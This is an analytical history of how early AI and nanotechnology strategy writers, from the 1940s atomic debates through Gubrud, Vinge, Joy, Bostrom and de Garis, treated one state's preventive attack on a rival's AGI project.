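# Preventive War in Early AI Strategy Writing: How Authors Before 2020 Treated State Attacks on a Rival's AGI Project

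## What a preventive attack on an AI project is, and the nuclear history behind the idea

A preventive attack on an AI project is one state's attack on another state's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, whether or not the rival is planning an attack of its own. Writers on AI strategy discussed the possibility well before governments paid much attention to it. They usually compared it to the situation from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The strength of that comparison depends on what people in the 1940s actually proposed, which later accounts often describe imprecisely.

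Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Since that work includes designing better AI, an AGI could help build its successor, which could do the same job faster. AI ability might then rise very rapidly, which is usually called an intelligence explosion. If two states are a year apart when it begins, the one behind may not stay just a year behind, as it would with most technologies. When AI is speeding up AI research, the gap can widen during that year because the leader's systems are doing research that the other state's systems cannot yet do.

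Getting from there to a military lead takes further assumptions. The leader would have to turn its research ability into military advantages, such as better weapons or a defence against its rival's missiles, before the rival caught up, stole the work or reacted. AGI could speed up the thinking this requires, but building and testing also take factories and time. Anyone who doubts that AGI would shorten those stages has much less reason to fear a rival's lead. But people who expect it to shorten everything may conclude that the first state to succeed could dominate all the others, and that its rivals can act only before that point.

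### Prevention, preemption and sabotage

Military definitions separate prevention from preemption by how near the danger is. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, quotes the US Defense Department's definitions at the time. A state starts a preventive war "in the belief that military conflict, while not imminent, is inevitable", and that waiting would be riskier. It attacks preemptively on the basis of "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". The definition of preventive war is a little narrow for AI, since a state might fear domination by a stronger rival without expecting a war. This report calls an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, with no attack by the rival in sight, and preemptive if a state makes it because it believes the rival is about to strike.

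The difference between preemptive and preventive attacks matters in law. In 1837 British forces destroyed the Caroline, an American ship carrying supplies to rebels in Canada, and Britain claimed self-defence. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, answered that this defence required a danger that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means" and no time to deliberate. International lawyers later adopted Webster's wording as the test for a lawful preemptive attack, and a preventive attack fails it almost by definition. But the US national security strategy of 2002 applied the word "preemptive" to threats whose time and place were still uncertain, as Blitz notes, and many early writers on AI say "preemptive" where they mean preventive.

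Sabotage means damaging a rival's project, usually covertly, without open war. It carries less risk of retaliation than bombing, but it may only delay the project.

Crisis instability is a situation in which striking first brings a large advantage, which puts pressure on each side to strike. It can turn a motive for prevention into a motive for preemption. If a laggard has a reason to attack before the leader finishes its project, the leader can recognize this and may strike first to forestall the attack. The laggard can foresee that, which gives it a reason to attack even earlier, so war can start even if neither side wants one.

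A state considering preventive war compares the harm it expects from fighting now with the harm it expects from living under a stronger rival later. It has to guess at both. The harm from fighting depends on whether the attack would work, how the victim would retaliate and how long the damage would hold the victim back. The harm from waiting depends on whether the rival's project would succeed, how much power it would bring and what the rival would do with that power. A government that expects a total and permanent loss may consider a war reasonable even if the same war would look absurd as a way to avoid a small loss of influence.

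Even then, both states would usually do better to strike a bargain than to fight. But the rising state would have to promise not to exploit its future power, and nothing will hold it to that promise once it has that power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Inspection and joint control are attempts to solve it, which is why the 1946 plans for sharing control of atomic energy belong to the same history as the talk of preventive war.

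It also matters whether the laggard attacks to stop the leader from succeeding or the leader attacks to keep the laggard from catching up. A laggard acts under a deadline, using existing, ordinary weapons against a project whose progress it can only estimate. A leader may already have the new weapon and must judge how soon the laggard will have it too. The American debate of the 1940s was entirely about an attack by the leader. The Soviet Union, then the laggard, chose espionage. According to a history from Y-12, the US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, information passed by the physicist Klaus Fuchs from inside the Los Alamos bomb laboratory was a key factor in Soviet progress. The nuclear precedent therefore offers little direct evidence about what drives a laggard to attack, and some evidence that a laggard has less need to attack if it can steal the work.

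### How long the monopoly would last

Any argument for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb depended on an estimate of when it would get one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could provide security. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, argued that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

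*Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that most experts expected the Soviet Union to take four or five years to build a bomb, while Bush and Groves expected it to take around twenty. This conflicts with Bush's earlier estimate with Conant, so either Bush grew more confident after the war or one of the accounts is wrong. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

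If the four-year estimate was right, a government that feared a Soviet bomb had to choose quickly between seeking an agreement, going to war and accepting the bomb. Under the twenty-year estimate it could put off that choice, and nobody would have had to defend a preventive war in 1946.

### What Russell, von Neumann and Groves said

Later writers who want to show that serious people considered attacking the Soviet Union tend to name the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, and sometimes Groves. The quality of the evidence varies widely among the three.

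Russell's record is the fullest. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) examined more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 to see whether each called for war outright or for an ultimatum, meaning war unless the Soviet Union accepted international controls. Perkins found ultimatums but no outright call for war. In a private letter of September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but called such a war something "which I should not dream of advocating". He took a harder line in a magazine article that October, proposing a world confederation with overwhelming force and writing that if the Soviet Union still refused to join after time for reflection, "A casus belli would not be difficult to find" (quoted in Blitz). In December 1947, Russell told the Royal Empire Society in London that the Western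 allies could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and added that Russia would probably acquiesce.

The moral case for the threat depended largely on the expectation that the Soviets would yield without war, and Russell lost that expectation in 1948. Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union was still refusing the American plan for international control of atomic energy. In March Russell recommended the threat again but ventured "no opinion" on whether it would succeed. In May he endorsed the same policy in a private letter to an American, Walter Marseille, and wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Perkins regards this letter as the only place where Russell backed an ultimatum while expecting a refusal.

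In November 1948, Russell answered a question after a talk at Westminster School in London with the remark that did most to establish his reputation as an advocate of preventive war. He said that if the Russians persisted in their aggressive policy, the West could fight before they had the bomb, fight after they had it, or submit. He dismissed submission and thought an earlier war was clearly better than a later one. *The Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb", and about a week later Russell denied having urged immediate war. Perkins accepts the denial because the remark was conditional and because the questioner had asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war.

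Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became British finance minister, remembered the talk half a century afterwards as a plain argument for an American first strike. When Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, pointed to Russell's condition, Lawson replied that Russell had expected the Russians to fulfil it. That is a fair point, since a condition the speaker thinks certain to be met does not restrain much. But the text of the talk was printed within weeks, which makes it better evidence than Lawson's memory, and in it Russell also recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they could not make war successfully.

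Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story of his support for a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In explaining his answer, he again described an ultimatum, to which the Russians would probably give way.

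Blitz argues that making a threat to avert a war is not the same as advocating one, and compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect of the death penalty to get a confession. In a reply, Perkins agreed with Blitz about what Russell had proposed and cared little whether it was called preventive war. The label matters a little to later writers who borrow the example, because Russell publicly wanted international control and thought a threat would secure it, whereas a state might bomb a rival just to stay ahead. The threat still had to be real, since, as Russell told the BBC, nobody can threaten "unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the policy of containing Soviet power, had warned in 1947 that open threats could push Moscow into a position where it could not back down even if doing so made sense. Blitz, who is sympathetic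 to Russell, admits that Russell never answered this objection.

The evidence that von Neumann advocated preventive war rests on one magazine article. In *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in *Life*, Blair (1957) reported that he was one of the few scientists to do so and that he was remarking in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair named no listener or occasion, and von Neumann had died before the article came out. Later books repeat the line, but Blitz traced their references back to *Life* and no further. Blair also reported von Neumann's settled view that world government was inevitable but could not come while Soviet communism ruled half the world, and that the United States should build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. This makes the opinion more credible than the exact words. The Soviet Union had already tested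 a bomb by 1950, so the remark, if he made it then, would have been an argument for using a shrinking lead, not for preserving the atomic monopoly.

In a January 1946 memorandum on the army of the future, Groves argued that a truly realistic United States would let no foreign power outside its firm alliances make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy such a power's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, the official collection of documents for 1946, opens with a memorandum by Groves. The January memorandum is the most direct statement of the leading state's case for preventive attack by anyone close to the bomb. But Groves was describing what realism would require, and he thought the United States too idealistic to do it. He also expected the Soviets to need two decades to build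 a bomb, and he submitted no plan for an attack.

### Why American governments refused

The idea went further inside the armed forces. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces it to the theory of strategic bombing, which held that no defence could stop all the bombers, so the best protection was to destroy them on the ground. "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit," one general said. Many officers assumed that Soviet commanders reasoned the same way and would open any war with a surprise attack on American cities, and that kind of fear makes a crisis unstable.

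In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its definition of aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy was able to do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs, sent the report to the White House and noted that the decision was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, attached a letter about legislation that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. The use of "retaliation" for a strike that would come first shows how easily planners moved from preemption to prevention.

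Perkins, relying on a 1987 book, describes secret Pentagon plans such as Broiler as plans for a surprise attack. Gentile presents Broiler, which the Joint Chiefs approved in November 1947, as a plan for bombing Soviet industry with atomic weapons early in a war. Officers can make such a plan even if their government has not decided to start a war, and nothing in Gentile's account suggests that the American government had.

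Two officials argued openly for preventive war in 1950, after the Soviet nuclear test. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in an August speech that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from the post.

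The reasons for refusing were partly military. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the public's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. Early studies also found that the Soviet army could easily overrun much of Western Europe, so an American first strike in 1948 would have begun a long war in which allies suffered badly. The same studies concluded that Soviet leaders would avoid a major war for several years anyway, which made waiting look less dangerous than advocates of attack supposed.

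Other reasons were political and moral. In a September 1945 memorandum to President Truman, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had argued that the bomb was a poor means of pressure even for smaller aims. He thought that demanding internal change in Russia as a condition of sharing the weapon would cause so much resentment that the change would become less likely. NSC-68, the secret strategy paper of April 1950 that called for a large military build-up, explicitly rejected a surprise attack in a passage that Blitz reproduces. It argued that such an attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", that Western Europeans would doubt its justice, and that victory would bring the country little closer to winning the ideological conflict. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against taking this as evidence of how people thought in the late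 1940s, since Truman was reading the later doctrine of deterrence back into years when planners thought mainly about winning.

All these reasons applied at once, so it is hard to say which was decisive. The United States never had to decide whether to launch an attack that promised quick victory with little loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used that gap in the historical record when he asked in 2014 whether an AI leader would hold back in the same way, according to *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's short retelling of his argument.

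### The Baruch Plan

The alternative to fighting over the atomic monopoly was to place it under international control. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, a senior public administrator. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, supplied the physics and much of the thinking. The consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after Acheson sent it to Byrnes in March (Acheson, 1946, *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

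The consultants began with the weakness of inspection. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes them as seeing "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection and "police-like methods". A civilian atomic industry uses much the same materials and plants as a weapons programme, so inspectors would have had to judge the intentions behind activities that looked innocent, in countries with strong motives to hide those intentions.

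The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous stages, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. States could keep activities that the consultants considered safe, such as power reactors running on fuel treated to make it hard to use in weapons. As OSTI describes it, control would rest less on inspection than on an international organisation that owned and ran the facilities. This would make cheating easier to recognise, because a national uranium mine would itself be a violation, and officials would not have to decide whether it served a bomb programme, as they would under a ban alone. The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries, so that a state that seized the ones on its own soil would not gain a large lead over the others.

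Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before presenting it in June 1946. The consultants had relied on early warning and had said little about penalties. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to escape punishment. The order of steps favoured the United States. According to *This Day In History*, the country would keep its bombs while the Authority was being set up, and would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the controls and penalties were in force.

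Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing stocks within three months. Talks on control would follow. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each proposal required the other side to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet leaders would have opened their territory to a uranium survey and given up their own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. If the arrangement had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its monopoly and learned a good deal about Soviet territory. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed all their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. In a 1946 paper that the State Department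 later published, the Joint Chiefs wrote that "No realistic system of inspection and control is as yet apparent" to guarantee against secret production. They still wanted the search for one to continue.

The proposal to remove the veto over punishment was a further obstacle. Most members of the United Nations tended to side with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishment. Dialogue Review gives this as the reason the plan collapsed, though it mistakenly counts the votes of the Warsaw Pact, which did not exist until 1955. Neither government changed its position. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it.

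The milder March 1946 plan for international control, which lacked Baruch's amendments, would probably have failed too, though nobody tested it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, months before anyone drafted such a plan, and Fuchs's information had already shortened the work. A government that expects a bomb of its own within a few years has little reason to sign away the right to build one, with or without a veto.

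Baruch's penalties could also lead to war, though he had little reason to dwell on this in public. If a great power began to make bombs and ignored every lesser penalty, war was the only one left. A war to stop a state from acquiring a weapon it has not yet built is preventive war, whoever authorises it. Russell's ultimatum was in effect the Baruch Plan with war threatened in advance.

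## 1986 to 2008: first strikes in writing on nanotechnology and early AI

The Baruch Plan ultimately depended on war against any state that built atomic weapons in defiance of it. The writers who returned to this problem in the 1980s and 1990s were mostly thinking about molecular nanotechnology. They imagined that it would build objects atom by atom using assemblers, tiny general-purpose machines that could also copy themselves. They discussed advanced AI in the same books and papers, sometimes as a way to get assemblers sooner and sometimes as a danger of its own.

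Nobody has built an assembler. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the field, was unsure how much policy research could achieve without more agreement on whether the technology is feasible. Most of the early arguments about war could still apply without assemblers, because they depend on how fast a state could produce weapons without human labour, and AI might make that possible in another way.

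### The first state with an assembler

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced assemblers to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler wrote that the first country to get assemblers could use them to build a decisive military force faster than any country had ever armed before. In this scenario, the leader attacks after its project has succeeded, and the victims are all the states that failed to keep up. Readers mostly remembered the book's warning about an accident in which self-copying machines escape and consume the living world.

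Drexler's answer was largely that the democracies should lead. He also wanted defences ready early, including an "active shield" of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. But a state that can shield itself against everyone else's weapons can also attack without much fear of retaliation, so the shield could give a rival that was behind a reason to act before the leader finished it. Drexler hoped that cooperation would deal with rivals' fears of such an attack.

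By 1997, people already disagreed about whether the first state with nanotechnology would dominate the rest. That August Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student, wrote to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, that he found "very dubious" someone's assumption that "the first nanopower won't obtain world dominion". Another member, Mark Grant, answered with a parody, which survives in an email by Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), *Re: Goo prophylaxis*. Grant invented list members in 1937 and 1337 who predicted that the first nuclear power and the first gunpowder power, respectively, would dominate the world.

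The joke is a fair reply to the view that a new weapon automatically brings dominion. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom's claim, because American restraint in the 1940s doesn't show what a state with a larger lead or fewer scruples could have done.

Bostrom's side of the argument stayed popular among writers on nanotechnology. *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, written some years later, predicted that a war in which only one side had the technology might end very quickly and leave the winner "in total command of the world". If both sides had it, the war could be relatively long and kill billions. The essay treats the one-sided war as the decisive one, whereas the most detailed early paper on the subject had reached nearly the opposite view, that such a war was unlikely and the danger lay in a contest between equals.

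### Gubrud on war between equals

That paper was Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which is about war and is one of the earliest texts to use the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud was in the physics department at the University of Maryland and wrote it for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology.

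Gubrud defined AGI by the jobs it could take over. It would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It would have to be able to do tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, but it would not need to be conscious or resemble a brain.

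Gubrud was arguing against the American military planners of the 1990s, who expected to stay ahead of everyone through better technology. Their confidence came from the 1991 war against Iraq. Gubrud pointed out that Iraq had been a generation behind, outnumbered and without allies, so the victory did not show how the same weapons would perform against a roughly equal opponent. He thought that people who fantasise about future weapons commonly assume that only their own side will have them.

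Gubrud argued that the need for human workers limited the scale of weapons production during the Cold War more than materials or technology did. Workers get tired and make mistakes, and they resist "being herded into senseless wars". Once AGI can replace them throughout industry and the armed forces, a government can order production or an attack without delay or resistance. A production system that needs no people can also, in principle, build more of itself. Gubrud therefore thought that AI might cause much the same trouble as assemblers even if assemblers proved unworkable.

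Gubrud then borrowed the ideas of crisis instability and arms race instability from Cold War strategy. Crisis instability is the pressure to strike first. Arms race instability exists when a state can gain a significant advantage by building weapons faster than its rival. If the rival can match each increase, and small differences don't matter much, neither side has a strong reason to hurry. Gubrud argued that neither condition holds with self-copying production.

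### What an hour's delay would cost

Gubrud estimated that an assembler system might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. A state that falls one generation behind then has about half as many machines as its rival. If two states begin with equal stocks that double every T minutes, and one starts d minutes late, the early starter has 2^(d/T) times as much as the other while both are growing. With a doubling time of 15 minutes, a 30-minute delay gives a ratio of 4 to 1, and a 60-minute delay gives 16 to 1.

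The ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep doubling. If each state starts with one unit, the early starter has 16 units when the late starter begins. An hour later, the early starter has 256 units and the late starter has 16.

The advantage disappears when growth stops. Suppose each state runs out of raw materials after 24 doublings, at about 17 million units. The early starter reaches that limit after six hours, when the late starter has about a million units. An hour later, the late starter has 17 million too. The head start therefore gives about five hours of 16-to-1 superiority, followed by an hour in which the advantage shrinks to nothing. A government that wants to use its advantage has to do so within those hours, and its rival can work this out as well.

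Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might be enough to assure a successful first strike. He offered no model of combat to support this, even though a modest numerical advantage often fails to decide ordinary wars. His argument was strongest for the oceans and orbit, where the two sides' forces would be mixed together. A side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage there before word spread, and the benefit of surprise would grow as these places became more crowded. During the Cold War, missile submarines had contributed to stability because they could hide at sea, but Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to expose them.

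The numbers depend heavily on the doubling time. If automated factories took a year to double instead of fifteen minutes, a state that started an hour late would be behind by less than a hundredth of one percent, and one that started a month late by about 6 percent. Gubrud conceded that ordinary manufacturing run by AI would copy itself much more slowly than assemblers would. This weakens his suggestion that AI alone leads to essentially the same dilemmas. AGI without assemblers could still make an arms race faster and cheaper, but a lead of a few hours would not decide the outcome unless the AGI also found a much faster way to build things. He expected early assembler systems to be slower too, and to need special facilities and large amounts of energy.

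The starting stocks matter as well. A state with sixteen times as much machinery could begin an hour late and still be level.

### Two routes to attack

Gubrud called the simplifying assumption of exactly equal rivals unrealistic, because one side would have smarter computers, machines that copied themselves faster, or more territory and resources. He described two ways these differences could lead to war.

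A state that knew it was inferior might begin its build-up early and in secret, to gain a lead it could not win in an open race. Once its enemies noticed and began building too, it might feel compelled to use that lead before losing it.

A superpower that has long kept a large arsenal might also start the war. If it sees a competitor building quickly from behind, it might attack while it is still stronger. Gubrud called this attack "preemptive", though it is preventive in the sense used here.

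In both cases the attacker expects to lose its current lead. The inferior state has a temporary lead in production, and the superpower has an old lead in arms. Gubrud's wars begin after the technology exists, and the attackers target weapons and the factories that make them. Neither attacker is a lagging state that strikes a laboratory because it expects the research there to succeed.

Gubrud did consider what states would do before that point. He thought no nation was likely to gain an overwhelming lead, but that rivals would fear one and want to prevent it, and he called this the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. In his account, a state that is behind responds by speeding up its own research. He never explained why it would not attack the leader's research instead, although he gave reasons that would bear on the choice, such as nuclear deterrence and the difficulty of getting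 far ahead.

Gubrud also expected states to send very small devices into each other's territory for spying and sabotage, which might blur the line between peace and war. Governments have traditionally tolerated spying in peacetime, but if a lagging state discovered devices that could disable its nuclear forces, that might be its last warning of an attack. It would have very little time to decide whether it had found espionage or the start of a war.

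Gubrud drew his historical comparison from the thirteen years between the first Soviet bomb in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when both sides had the weapon and kept gaining new means of delivering it. Through the 1950s, he wrote, American forces stood ready to deliver a massive preemptive strike if a major war looked inevitable, and they kept that posture even after the Soviet Union could credibly retaliate. Ballistic missiles then cut the warning time to minutes. Because his theory is about equals, this period is a better precedent than the American monopoly, which later became the common comparison. But the war didn't happen, which is awkward for the theory. Gubrud replied that it had been only a few accidents or bad decisions away, and that nanotechnology would undermine the fear of retaliation that had held both sides back.

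### Why Gubrud doubted a decisive lead

Gubrud accepted that a state far enough ahead could disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties. He thought such a state would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that kept competitors down or let them catch up. The United States faced the same choice in 1945, with lower stakes, but Gubrud did not expect any state to face it again.

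One reason was economic. Research towards assemblers was a worldwide academic and industrial effort, and Gubrud expected the industry to develop in several countries at about the same time. Developing assemblers early would be disproportionately expensive, so even a very large American programme might gain only a few years. For the same reason, a country that could not afford a Manhattan Project might develop them not much later than one that could.

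He also doubted that a leading country would use its advantage. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined, and even then politicians might not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. A democratic government would probably be unwilling to start a war with a big, resourceful country that had not provoked it, even if that country had no working nuclear weapons left. Meanwhile, the possible targets would be hurrying to catch up.

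A nuclear-armed laggard could also protect itself without attacking, by building more warheads, hiding them better and finding new ways to deliver them. Gubrud thought that China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in a decade or so with conventional technology, which would delay the day when a leader could disarm them. But he feared the result would be a larger balance of terror that might still be unstable. In a much later commentary on the race between the United States and China, LawAI likewise argued that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, remains the race's most important element.

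These doubts are compatible with the arithmetic. A state could be years ahead of its rival in research and still not dare to attack, while two states with the same technology could go to war because one started building a few hours earlier. Gubrud thought the research lead would be small and the differences in production dangerous.

### An integrated security system

Gubrud's proposed remedy began with ordinary arms control. He thought a complete ban on using nanotechnology in weapons was too easily dismissed as unverifiable, because arms control depends above all on governments' will to cooperate. He saw the greatest threat as the quantity of arms a state might produce. Other states could check that it was not producing them or preparing the facilities to do so, provided it let them keep monitors on its territory. He wanted governments to set this up in peacetime, because the threat of violence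 in a serious crisis would probably make them withdraw from a weak agreement. He also called for a ban on weapons in orbit, settled rules on the resources of space and the oceans, and nuclear disarmament, which he thought urgent even though he had just argued that nuclear weapons might restrain a nanotechnological war.

By his own estimates, a mature system could go from a small stock of machines to a full arsenal in as little as a day, building any special facilities as it went. Inspectors who saw the buildup start would give their governments only hours of warning. The monitoring would work best against the slow early systems, whose special facilities would take time to prepare.

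Gubrud thought that in the long run only "an integrated international security system", or effectively a single global regime, could prevent the next world war. He did not want a world government that might become a tyranny, and he hoped that nations could agree on common laws while keeping their own within their borders. In his conference abstract, he acknowledged that such arrangements would need unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if states kept threatening each other. The abstract is vague about how the system would deal with a powerful member that began to arm. Baruch had proposed swift punishment without a veto. Gubrud mentioned collective security but said less about what it would do when the offender had a 16-to-1 lead.

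### Bans and relinquishment

Some writers of the period doubted that states could agree to stop developing AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence was unavoidable if it was possible, and he expected it between 2005 and 2030. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it.

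Vinge's essay discusses racing a rival but not attacking one. His argument against bans assumes that a state that forbids the work at home can do nothing to stop another state from continuing it. If the first state can use force, the same competitive pressure can become an argument for attacking. When a rival is certain to go ahead whatever it promises, a treaty offers no protection, and the remaining options are to race or attack.

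Two other parts of Vinge's view make a preventive attack harder to plan or justify. He thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, and that the human era might be over within a month or two, or a day or two. A rival government could hardly count on noticing in time. He also denied that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". If so, a state has no reason to fear that its rival will use the machine to rule the world, because the rival won't control it. The state may still want to stop the project for fear of the machine itself, but a government that took that fear seriously would have to stop its own project too.

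In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* (2000), Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a new way because their products could copy themselves. Small groups might then cause mass destruction with little more than knowledge. Joy rejected Drexler's active shield because it might itself attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body it protects. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

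Joy found a precedent in the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal of 1946, which he described as a form of relinquishment. Following the historian Richard Rhodes, he suggested that Baruch had doomed the plan by adding conventional sanctions, though Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. He took more encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions, and from the conventions on biological and chemical weapons that followed.

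Joy explained why his proposal would be harder to enforce than atomic control. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well, and radioactivity made tests easier to detect. But companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets. Verification would require access to private laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists willing to report violations despite serious personal consequences.

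Joy feared an arms race over these technologies, perhaps more than anything else, because such a race is very hard to end once it begins. But his argument doesn't discuss one state attacking another, and he did not propose force against a government that refused to give them up. The biological weapons treaty is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme in violation of it. If a state similarly broke an agreement to relinquish a technology that could destroy the biosphere, the others would have to decide how to respond, and Joy did not say what they should do.

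### Bostrom's last resort

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential, Bostrom recommended keeping "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". This is the plainest argument in the early literature for attacking a state over its technology, and it centers on nanotechnology.

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler. Experts can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable defence against them, and designs for such replicators may be on the internet. Most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Sooner or later a hostile state, a hate group or a lone individual will release something that destroys the biosphere. The only way to prevent this is to keep the technology from spreading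 until the defences are ready.

He hoped most states would accept temporary limits on the use of assemblers, along with thorough monitoring. The others would come under pressure to join, and if persuasion failed, the coalition would have to use or threaten force. In this example, the attacker is a powerful state or coalition that may well have the technology already, and the victim is a state that refuses to be regulated. The purpose is to prevent extinction, not to stop a rival from dominating the world.

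A preventive attack is normally hard to defend because the target has done nothing yet. Bostrom's answer was to treat the dangerous work itself as the offence. He wrote that a decision to go ahead without sufficient regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", since it would put the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. On this view the attack is a kind of self-defence, even though the danger is not imminent under the Caroline test and the state may intend no harm.

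He added that the intervention should use no more force than needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' choices. He also wanted the public to think about the moral question in advance, because democracies find it difficult to act before anyone has seen a disaster, and in this case the first disaster could leave no chance to act afterward.

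Bostrom's argument is persuasive if, as his example assumes, inaction would very likely lead to extinction, the attack would work, and no gentler option remains. Real governments would be guessing at all three, and they could also gain from disarming a competitor. A state that wanted to protect its own lead in nanotechnology could give exactly the same reasons. Bostrom also did not discuss retaliation, and it is hard to see how his argument holds if the country that refuses has a large nuclear arsenal. A nuclear war would be terrible, and it might not even stop the research. Gubrud had raised this difficulty five years earlier.

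Bostrom thanked Gubrud in his acknowledgements and cited Gubrud's paper for the claim that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises less stable than nuclear weapons had. He also shared Gubrud's long-term hope that an "integrated international security system" would replace national strength. But he added a role for force in getting there, which is hard to reconcile with Gubrud's warning that threats make such systems collapse.

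The same paper contains most of the premises for an argument about attacking an AI project. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the likelier causes of extinction. He also suggests that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could found a repressive world government and make it permanent. Rival states would have strong reasons to prevent either outcome, yet he never applies his argument for last-resort force to AI. He wants superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first replicators and the defences against them. He describes its own risks as ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what". If so, attacking an AI project would mostly delay superintelligence, and in 2002 Bostrom thought such a delay would be harmful.

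### De Garis and a war between factions

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who had worked on building artificial brains, put a first strike over AI at the centre of *The Artilect War* (2005). The book predicts a conflict late in the twenty-first century over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. The group de Garis calls Cosmists want to build them and regard this as humanity's highest purpose. The Terrans think the machines might exterminate humanity and are willing to kill to prevent their creation. De Garis expected the war to kill billions, because by then both sides would have far more destructive weapons than those of the twentieth century.

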